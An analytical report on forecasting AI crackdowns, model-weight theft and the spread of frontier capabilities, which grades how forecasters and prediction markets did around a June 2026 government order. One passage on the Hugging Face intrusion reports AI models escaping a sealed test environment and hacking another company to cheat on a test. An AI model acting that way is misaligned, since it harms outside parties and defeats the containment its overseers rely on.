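As of December 2026, the estimated chance of another order in the next year depends on the starting date used. It is 1 − (4/5)^1.5, or 28%, counting from ChatGPT's launch four years earlier, and 1 − (8/20)^1.5, or 75%, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview eight months earlier.

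Other assumptions change the exponent. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) recommends an exponent of 2 if one event occurred in a period that the forecaster fixed in advance, and 1 if the forecaster chose a period that starts with the event, because such a period was bound to contain one.

| Start of the count | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
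| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Trump's return to office, January 2025 | 35% | 47% | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 60% | 75% | 84% |

The start date matters much more than the exponent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the event became significantly more likely. That could be the launch of ChatGPT, when governments first had a widely used model to restrict, or of Mythos Preview, which changed minds in the White House. But a forecaster who picks Mythos Preview because the order came soon afterwards is almost starting the count at the event, so 60% is probably a fairer estimate than 75%.

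The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because policy tends to change in bursts. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 only two weeks after it acted against Anthropic. The true chance may be well above 28% in one year and close to zero in the next.

Some critics reject this kind of calculation altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no past record can be used to estimate the odds of human extinction caused by AI, because it would be so unlike anything that has happened before. Crackdowns are easier to estimate because one has happened and governments have halted other technologies before, but a single event is still compatible with any probability from 20% to 84%.

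### When a few events do most of the damage

Past government restrictions have varied so much in length that their average is a poor guess for how long the next restriction on a model will last. The June order lasted 19 days, and Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted about four weeks. The American halt to new reactor licences after Three Mile Island lasted about a year, and the pause in funding for risky virus research lasted a little over three years. The average of these four is about 13 months, and the virus pause accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. Germany's seven oldest reactors have been shut since 2011, and including their closure as a fifth case raises the average to about four years.

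Statisticians call a quantity heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives a formula for the most common kind, in which the chance of exceeding a size *K* shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−α):

average size of events above *K* = *K* × α / (α − 1)

A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, losses above $1 billion average $3 billion. But 81% of these losses are smaller than the average, so if a company has seen three of them, there is a 53% chance that all three were below average. With a bell curve, by contrast, events above a high threshold exceed it only slightly.

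The worst loss so far is also a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. After nine losses, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of setting a new record. With an α of 1.5, the new record would on average be three times the old one, so a company that had saved just enough to cover the old record would be badly short of money.

Taleb's examples of heavy-tailed quantities include deaths in wars and damage from earthquakes and hurricanes. There have been too few thefts and crackdowns in AI to estimate their tail exponent, α. A laboratory's own losses are limited because investors can't lose more than they put in, but no such limit applies to the harm from a dangerous model that anyone can download. The small amount of harm so far is therefore weak evidence about how bad it could get.

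### Whether something happens and how bad it is

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish yes-or-no predictions from exposure to an event whose effects could be of any size. Taleb gives the example of a trader who confidently predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall, because he thinks a fall is less likely but could be enormous.

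Suppose two laboratories each have a 4% chance of losing more than $1 billion to a theft. If the tail exponent α is 3 for the first laboratory, its average loss from such a theft is $1.5 billion, and its expected loss is $60 million. If α is 1.15 for the second, its average loss is $7.7 billion, and its expected loss is about $307 million. A forecaster who correctly gives both laboratories a 4% chance has still missed the fivefold difference in expected loss.

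Taleb and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, never finished their joint paper and have since disagreed about how much yes-or-no forecasts are worth. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues argue that skill at yes-or-no questions provides no information about exposure, meaning how much someone stands to gain or lose. They ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

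Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that their tournaments used questions about events to which experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, and that their methods should help less as events get rarer. But they point out that preparing for disasters quickly becomes expensive, and that choosing which ones to prepare for requires at least a rough idea of how likely they are. Otherwise, a frightening enough story could stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

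Tetlock's argument is hard to reject, because a laboratory that ignores a danger has in effect judged it to be unlikely. Taleb is right that the laboratory also needs to know how large the loss could be. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a method that would help it estimate this. The laboratory could ask what length of restriction has only a 10% chance, or a 1% chance, of being exceeded, instead of asking whether a government will restrict a model for more than a month.

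AI models that are good at forecasting whether an event will happen can be bad at forecasting how large it will be. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared language models on paired questions about the same simulated worlds. More capable models were more accurate on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate when forecasting a range of sizes far ahead (a correlation of −0.42), because of errors at the top of the range. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also found that models set their upper estimates too low over longer periods. A laboratory that chose an AI forecaster by its yes-or-no record could therefore get worse forecasts of disasters.

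### Why scores barely separate good forecasters from bad ones

Forecasting tournaments usually use a version of the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a low score is good. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

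*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) explains that the first term on the right is the same for every forecaster because it comes from chance. The expected penalty for a wrong forecast is therefore only (*p* − *q*)².

If the true chance of a theft is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the laboratory may spend far too little on security. But under squared-error scoring, the expected penalty for that error is only 0.009², or 0.000081. Saying 40% when the true chance is 50% brings an expected penalty of 0.01, more than 120 times as large.

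A penalty this small is hard to distinguish from luck. Over 100 independent questions with a true chance of 1% each, there is a 37% chance that none of the events will happen. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time scores better than one who correctly said 1%. It would take about 2,000 such questions for the expected gap between their scores to be twice its typical random variation.

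Even on ordinary questions, it can also take a long time to tell which forecaster is better. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated a perfect forecaster and several less accurate ones. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 forecasters and 100 questions, in which the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate and the most accurate forecaster never won. That result depends on the field including several near-perfect forecasters, who all give almost the same answers. It also depends on forecasters making independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and share many of their mistakes.

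Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for rare events because it penalizes overconfidence near zero much more heavily. The average penalty is 0.014 for forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, and 0.020 for forecasting 40% when it is 50%, so the rule treats the two errors as similarly important. But separating the two forecasters of rare events would still take about 1,100 questions, because changing the scoring rule doesn't make the events more frequent.

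Scores from different tournaments also can't be fairly compared, according to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). Someone who always says 1% about events that happen 1% of the time has a Brier score of about 0.01 without special insight, while a perfect forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25.

Researchers have looked for faster ways to get feedback:

- **Simulated worlds.** *ForecastBench-Sim* replays a simulated world to see how often an event happens, though skill in a game may not carry over to Washington.
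- **Past events.** Testing AI forecasters on events that have already happened is quick, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the event can leak into the test.
- **Other people's forecasts.** Karger and colleagues suggest that teams of skilled forecasters predict each other's answers, which gives them feedback within days. The teams could still share a blind spot and score well.

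### Secrecy, individual officials and self-defeating forecasts

All of these methods depend on somebody eventually finding out what happened, but a theft of weights may never be discovered. Suppose spies have a 30% chance of stealing a leading model each year, and the public learns of one theft in ten. Over four years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, but the chance that the public hears of none is 0.97⁴, or 89%. Outsiders could therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of public cases. A forecasting tournament would probably count those years as free of theft and reward the forecasters who gave the lowest chances.

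Crackdowns are usually public, but they can depend on a few people's decisions, as the June order did. If two candidates for commerce secretary are equally likely to get the job, and one would have a 10% chance of issuing such an order and the other a 50% chance, the right forecast is 30%. Once either is appointed, that forecast will be 20 points too high or too low. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels out their individual errors, but it can't add information that none of them has.

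A good warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a laboratory a 20% chance of theft, and the laboratory then improves its security until the chance is 5%. If no theft follows, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.04, which is worse than the 0.0025 of a rival who said 5% from the start. Yet if the laboratory had listened to the rival, it might not have improved its security. Forecasts can also make an event more likely, as when developers who expect a ban on open models hurry to publish their weights before it starts.

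### Disputes about what counts

The estimated chance of another crackdown depends on which past events count as crackdowns, and people who agree on what happened can disagree about that. Using the Jeffreys prior and a record that starts at ChatGPT's launch, counting only the June order gives a 28% chance of another crackdown in the next year. Including Italy's block on ChatGPT raises the chance to 43%. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic could also count, because it restricted the use of Claude, and including it raises the chance to 54%.

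These percentages don't really conflict, because each is the chance of a different event. A laboratory worried about losing all its American sales has little use for a figure that includes a four-week block in Italy. Taleb argues that when tails are heavy, there is no typical "disaster", so a yes-or-no question about one has no clear meaning. A precise question, such as whether a government will keep a leading model off sale for at least 30 days, avoids the ambiguity, but it excludes a 29-day ban and doesn't distinguish a 30-day ban from a ten-year one.

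### How often technology has jumped

A break could also come from the technology itself, if a model turned out far more capable than the trend suggested. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in other technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020. It collected about ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019) and studied 38 trends in areas such as bridges, explosives and ships.

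The researchers measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted any jump of more than ten years, and judged separately whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

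The researchers found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends, caused by 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century's progress relative to a clear earlier trend. One was the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. Two AI cases, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet, showed no jump of more than ten years. The researchers had only two years of data from before AlexNet.

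AI Impacts calls these numbers a loose upper bound on how often technology jumps, because it deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain a jump. The measured size of a jump can also depend on how a researcher draws the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of one trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for accelerating growth.

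The survey is even less informative about proliferation. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months and a thief posts the best closed model online, open models gain about four months of progress at once. That could seriously harm a laboratory, but it falls far below the survey's ten-year minimum. A crackdown would appear in a record of technological progress only if it slowed the technology down.

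People could have foreseen some of the jumps that *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) surveys, and this may be its most useful lesson. It describes how missiles suddenly became the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic in 1957. Rockets had been improving faster than planes, but their speed didn't matter until they could cross the ocean. Anyone following both trends could have predicted the jump. AI could have similar thresholds. An open model that can complete nine steps of a ten-step cyberattack may be of little use to an amateur, and a small improvement could then make the whole attack possible.

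### What helps

Scenarios, detailed stories about how events might unfold, can help a laboratory notice dangers it would otherwise miss, but they are much less useful for estimating probabilities. A story with six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 26% chance of coming true. rai and NunoSempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, argue that such reasoning has a poor record and tends to miss surprises. They were raising money for a monitoring service, a competing approach, but the calculation above supports their argument.

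Conditional forecasts break a question into parts. Suppose there is a 15% chance that someone will use an open model in a major cyberattack next year. The chance of a ban on open models is 60% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a ban is

0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.13

The parts are more useful than the total, because a laboratory can use them to decide what to watch for. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build networks of such questions about AI risk, to find the ones whose answers would be most informative. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. According to Asterisk (2026), conditional questions on the forecasting site Metaculus have attracted little interest from the people they were meant to help.

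Early indicators, such as a draft bill or a sudden improvement in a model's hacking scores, let forecasters update their estimates every week instead of guessing years ahead. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, can track a danger that is already in the news. The magazine Asterisk argues that they are bad at finding new dangers because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. It also argues that current markets on AI are too poor to help anyone make a decision.

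Indicators produce many false alarms when the event is rare. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that skilled forecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept an alarm in half of the cases where nothing happens. If the yearly chance of a break is 4%, the chance after an alarm is

(0.04 × 0.84) / (0.04 × 0.84 + 0.96 × 0.50) = 0.065

An increase from 4% to 6.5% would justify a response that takes little effort, such as checking who has access to the weights, but not closing the laboratory's servers to the outside world. The real improvement may be smaller, since the estimate assumes events that happen much more than 4% of the time.

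A plan that works under several outcomes needs less precise forecasts. The invented laboratory at the start of this report would be $30 billion short if its revenue collapsed. Suppose that holding an extra $30 billion in cash costs it $1.5 billion a year in lost growth, and that bankruptcy would destroy $100 billion of value. The extra cash is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a collapse is above 1.5%. The laboratory would make the same choice whether the chance was 4% or 10%, but it would still need to tell 1% from 2%.

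Cash and compute contracts that let the laboratory cut its spending when sales fall would help after either a theft or a government order. An isolated network protects only against theft, and early government testing mainly reduces the risk of a crackdown. A laboratory that can't tell which break is more likely should probably pay first for the measures that help with both.

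## How forecasts of these events have fared

Before 12 June 2026, nobody appears to have published a probability that the US government would force a frontier model off the market. Forecasters had made numerical forecasts of related events, though, and after the order they made dozens of dated predictions about how it would end. Others have forecast when open or Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

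### Before the June order

On the closest question, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 1.9% chance in late October 2025 that the United States would, before 2026, restrict foreign access to some generative AI APIs, which let customers' software use a hosted model. A broader question about export controls on generative AI software (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) stood at 18%.

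The 1.9% covered only about 65 days. If the risk had been the same every day, the chance of a restriction by 12 June, 228 days after the forecast, would have been

1 − 0.981^(228/65) = 0.065

Events with a 6.5% chance do happen, so the June order doesn't show that these forecasters were wrong.

The wording of other questions excluded the order. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) asked about controls on frontier AI by 31 July 2026. Its subject and period fit, but it counted only controls that applied broadly, not to a single company. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter went to Anthropic alone, so a forecaster who answered 0% could have earned a perfect score without foreseeing the order.

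By May 2026 forecasters could see that the White House was changing course, but they were asking about rules for the whole industry. X-Risk Daily (2026) reports that forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, gave a 32% chance that the government would regulate all releases from frontier laboratories by 3 November. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 26% for a new federal requirement on AI companies in 2026. President Trump's order of 2 June made testing voluntary, and Congress passed no AI safety law, so those who thought both events unlikely have been right so far. Neither forecast would have helped them foresee the letter sent to one company ten days after the order.

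Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* looks like the best long-range forecast. In July 2025 it gave a 77% chance of such controls by 2028, and its author had said that restrictions on API access could count. But one commenter argued that the answer was already yes, because in January 2025 the Biden administration had published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take full effect. Some of the 77% may therefore reflect bets on how the author would treat the old rule.

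In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave a 5% chance that the government would require a licence for transfers to anyone outside the United States. The Biden rule, published a month later, came close to this, though it largely exempted 18 close allies.

### FutureSearch's four causes

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, published its first estimate on 18 June, six days into the shutdown, and updated it on 20 and 23 June. Its author used the company's AI forecaster to answer dozens of questions separately for each of four possible causes of the order, then corrected contradictions between the answers. Weighting each answer by the probability of its cause gave an overall forecast. For the chance that Fable 5 would return with its abilities materially reduced, the sum was:

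| Cause of the order | Chance that this was the cause | Chance of a weakened return if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leverage | 52% | 22% | 11.4% |
| Worry about foreign access | 30% | 21% | 6.3% |
| Sincere mistake | 10% | 14% | 1.4% |
| Dangerous capability | 8% | 58% | 4.6% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **about 24%** |

The dangerous-capability case accounts for almost a fifth of the total despite its small weight, because only a real danger in the model would call for a weaker one. The rest of the argument about motives hardly affects the answer. Doubling the weight of dangerous capability to 16%, and shrinking the others in proportion, raises the total only to 27%.

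It is hard to say whether the 24% was a good forecast. Anthropic brought back the same model with a stricter filter, and some customers complained that it was worse. People could disagree about whether that is a "material" reduction, and FutureSearch did not grade the question.

The probabilities FutureSearch assigned to the causes are just as hard to grade, since nobody outside the government knows why it acted. The dispute ended in a negotiated compromise, but this reveals little about the cause because FutureSearch had considered a compromise about equally likely under all four. It gave a 49% chance of one if the cause was politics, 54% if it was foreign access, 45% if it was a mistake and 49% if the model was dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the compromise lowers the probability of politics only from 52% to 51% and raises that of foreign access only from 30% to 32%.

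### How well FutureSearch did

On 1 July FutureSearch judged that it had done well on three of its four main forecasts. It had expected Fable 5 to return around 9 July, and the model returned on 1 July. It had also expected a compromise, and expected Mythos 5 to stay restricted to approved organisations. It acknowledged that its forecast about foreign customers was clearly wrong.

This is a little generous, as its forecasts of who would regain access, and when, show:

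| Access restored | FutureSearch's median on 23 June | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 for Americans | 9 July | 1 July |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Early August | 26 June |
| Mythos 5 for approved organisations | December | 26 June |
| Fable 5 for foreign customers | Spring 2027 | 1 July |

FutureSearch correctly predicted that Mythos 5 would stay restricted, but its forecast of when the model would return was off by more than five months. It also got the order of events badly wrong, expecting Americans to get Fable 5 back before anyone got Mythos 5, and foreigners to wait until the following year.

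FutureSearch got the sequence wrong even though it was one of its most confident conclusions. Its AI forecaster had produced the same sequence under all four causes, in separate runs that could not see one another, and the author took this as a useful check. But the runs all seem to have shared the assumption that, because the order was aimed at foreigners, Anthropic would first verify its users' nationality and reopen Fable 5 to Americans. FutureSearch expected this to become possible around 8 July. Instead, Anthropic satisfied the government with a new filter, and Commerce lifted the order for everyone, so the forecast date was nearly right but the reasoning behind it was wrong. Running one forecaster many times averages out its random errors but does not correct an assumption it makes every time.

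FutureSearch had also asked for a restoration date without going through the four causes, and got 2 July. The author set this answer aside in favour of the more elaborate method because it assumed a quick settlement, which had not appeared. The simple forecast was off by one day. That could easily be luck, but it does not support using the more elaborate method.

### What traders expected

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money on the same dates. A contract that costs 57 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens implies about a 57% chance of that event. Lower is better for the Brier scores below, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

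| Forecast | Fable 5 available to | Chance | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 15 June | Americans by 22 June | 59.5% | No | 0.35 |
| Polymarket, 15 June | Americans by 1 July | 78.5% | Yes | 0.05 |
| Kalshi, mid-June | Anyone before 10 July | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Polymarket, 23 June | Americans by 1 July | 34% | Yes | 0.44 |
| FutureSearch, 23 June | Americans by 1 July | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
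| FutureSearch, 23 June | Foreign customers by 1 July | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |

The prices for 15 June come from CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), and those for mid-June come from Kalshi's news site. Traders on Polymarket did not have good information until 1 July. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* shows a price of 99 cents that day, up 75 cents in a day, so just before the news traders thought restoration by 3 July was only about 24% likely.

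Traders' forecasts were most accurate when they had the least information. By 25 June, both markets had settled near 30% for a return by 1 July. FutureSearch observed that they had moved to match its forecast, but the move made them less accurate.

Part of that fall was reasonable, because time was running out. A 78.5% chance of restoration within 16 days implies a steady chance of about 9% a day. A trader who kept assuming that daily chance would still have lowered their estimate to 44% by 25 June, with six days left. Only the further drop to 30% reflects pessimism, and traders had grounds for it, because the order was still in force even though President Trump had said on 19 June that Anthropic was no longer a threat. Time running out has the same effect on any question with a deadline. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025), the crowd's estimate for new American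 controls on chips, cloud access or weights in 2025 fell from 55% in May to 10% in December.

Small differences in wording matter too. Kalshi's mid-June article gave a 57% chance that Fable 5 would return "before July 1". It returned on 1 July, so that forecast was wrong if read literally, while Polymarket's "by July 1" was right.

### The forecast for Anthropic's finances

FutureSearch also ran its financial forecast for Anthropic again after the order, so that the difference would show how much damage the order had done. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives these results, with ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time:

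| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Date of share sale, median | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Date of share sale, late end of range | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Chance of a sale before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Value 90 days after the sale, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Value 90 days after the sale, low end of range | $750 billion | $627 billion |

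The medians barely moved, and the small rise in value came from SpaceX's successful share sale rather than from anything at Anthropic. Nearly all the damage from the order was in the bad cases, which the medians don't show. FutureSearch reasoned that Anthropic would have to describe the order in its prospectus and that regulators might ask another round of questions. This could delay Anthropic's share sale past the holidays and into the next year, when the dispute might have hardened.

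Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, four weeks before the median forecast date, and was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began. Its 90-day value will not be known until February. The original forecast of 88% scores slightly better than the revised 78%, but lowering it may still have been right, because nobody knew on 18 June that the order would end within two weeks.

FutureSearch had predicted that lifting the order would undo perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of the damage. When it ran the forecast again in July, the low end of the value range rose back to about $720 billion, regaining 76% of the drop. The two forecasts agree with each other, but this is a much weaker test than comparing them with actual events.

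Traders had already seen one government attack do Anthropic little harm. After the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk in February, the Polymarket chance that it would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so the traders were right to stay confident. They also gave the designation only a 28% chance of remaining in force. That forecast can't be clearly judged yet, because the courts have so far split on the designation.

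### Would it happen again?

In June, forecasters disagreed widely about whether other laboratories would receive similar orders. FutureSearch (2026) put the chance that another frontier developer would receive one before 2027 at 12%, rising to 20% by the middle of 2027 and 30% by the end of that year. It noted that the other laboratories had agreed to government testing and were not fighting the administration in court. Manifold's market *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) stood at 52% for the rest of 2026.

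Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Manifold's question covered any binding new restriction on any other American model, including Anthropic's own, even if it applied to a single country or the government soon withdrew it. No such restriction had become public by 5 December, though outsiders might not know of one because is-informed letters are confidential. Both questions run to the end of the month, but the lower forecast looks better so far.

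Three days after FutureSearch's last update, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This counts for neither question because it was a request, not an order. But a third market, also on Manifold, gave a 20% chance that something comparable would happen to an OpenAI model in 2026, and its creator promised not to be legalistic. People could reasonably resolve that market either way. FutureSearch was right that no order was coming, but OpenAI's customers still had to wait 12 days for the model.

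A question about a single date can be misleading in a different way. In November FutureSearch gave a 92% chance that a model of Mythos's class would be on sale on 21 May 2027, up from 85% in June. It put the chance of a government restriction being in force that day at 5 to 6%. An order as short as June's covers a given day only if it starts in the 19 days before. If every order were that short, a 5.5% chance would therefore require about one order a year:

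0.055 / (19/365) = 1.06

If each order lasted a year, one every 18 years would be enough. The 92% is consistent with both futures, even though a customer would want to prepare very differently for each.

### Forecasts of how fast models would spread

On 13 April 2026, within a week of Mythos Preview's announcement, Sempere (2026) published the Sentinel forecasters' estimate of when an open-source model would have similar abilities. Their central date was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 by March 2027, defining a match as a score of 160 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.6 in April.

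When a reader asked whether the group had changed its mind, the reply on Sentinel's blog was that the two forecasts seemed consistent, and that Chinese developers would reach that level if the trend continued, unless they ran short of chips. The forecasts do seem consistent, because the first gives a date by which the event is about as likely as not, and the chance should be higher three months later.

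The April forecast has held up well, though its central date may have been slightly late. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 more than three months before that date, and the model is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks. But the April question did not define "Mythos-level", and a model can match Mythos Preview at building attacks without matching it at everything else. The later question avoids this problem by using an index score.

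In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted an exact date by extrapolating the shrinking gap between open and closed models to zero. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model was still about three months behind on that date. Sentinel's two-year range reflected the uncertainty much better than an exact date did.

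Sentinel also made one of the few public forecasts of how much harm might follow. In April it gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would do more than $15 billion of damage within a year, and its aggregate put a 5% chance on damage above $78 billion. If large losses follow a power law (a Pareto distribution), those two points imply a tail exponent of

ln(14/5) / ln(78/15) = 0.62

If the exponent is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. Real losses have a limit, so this result suggests that the forecasters could not estimate the expected damage. Their individual estimates for the $78 billion figure ranged widely, from $10 billion to $300 billion. The forecast year ends in April 2027.

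### The Hugging Face intrusion

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that people should not have been surprised that OpenAI's models could break into another company, even though this required exploiting at least three previously unknown security flaws. Expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models were this capable.

The claim that the models' ability was unsurprising is sound. It was made in hindsight, the day after OpenAI admitted the incident, but the benchmarks were public beforehand. The incident also required the models to attempt a crime in order to cheat on a test, and OpenAI's supposedly sealed environment to fail. A good benchmark score doesn't show how likely either was.

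Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) shows a 7% chance of confirmation by that deadline that the models took any of OpenAI's weights during the intrusion. The chance that they took weights must be at least as high, since a theft can happen without anyone confirming it.

### A general tendency to expect too little

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, missed by the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed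 $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

These forecasts were about steady progress rather than thefts or crackdowns. But anyone who expects dangerous abilities two years later than they arrive will also expect governments to react two years later than they do, and will give a low probability to a government order in the meantime. That may be part of why nobody was asking about such an order in early 2026. However, not every forecast underestimated government action. Sentinel's 32% for regulation of all frontier releases was, if anything, too high.

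### What so few cases can show

Forecasters need different skills to imagine a kind of event, predict when it will happen, and predict its course once it has begun, and there is limited evidence for each skill.

Forecasters had imagined part of the June order, though there was no direct forecast of it. Metaculus and Manifold had questions about cutting off foreigners' access to hosted models well before the government did it. A laboratory could have used those questions to prepare, even if it didn't trust the probabilities. If Anthropic had built a way to check its users' nationality, it might have kept Fable 5 on sale to Americans. But nobody seems to have asked what would happen if the government just wrote to one company. Polymarket's question about the removal of "another" major model, which Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026) was tracking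 by 4 July, came only after the first removal.

There is almost no evidence that anyone could have predicted the date. The 1.9% forecast covered a period in which nothing happened, and the only specific long-range forecast had a window that ran until 2028.

Forecasters seem to have been best at predicting the order's course. This is unsurprising, because by then they knew who was negotiating, what each side wanted and which deadlines were coming. But "a compromise" is a broad outcome that is fairly easy to predict, and FutureSearch was badly wrong about who would benefit from it.

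All of these results depend on one decision by Commerce on 30 June, so they count as a single test. If Lutnick had lifted the order two weeks later, FutureSearch's forecast of 9 July would have looked shrewd and Polymarket's early traders would have looked naive. Todd's comparison covers many more forecasts, but they are also linked, because faster AI progress raises both benchmark scores and revenue.

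There has been only one shutdown so far, too few to show reliably which of two estimates is more accurate, even when they are as far apart as 78.5% and 29%. If one of these were the true chance each time, it would take about six independent shutdowns, on average, for the evidence to favour it over the other by 20 to 1.
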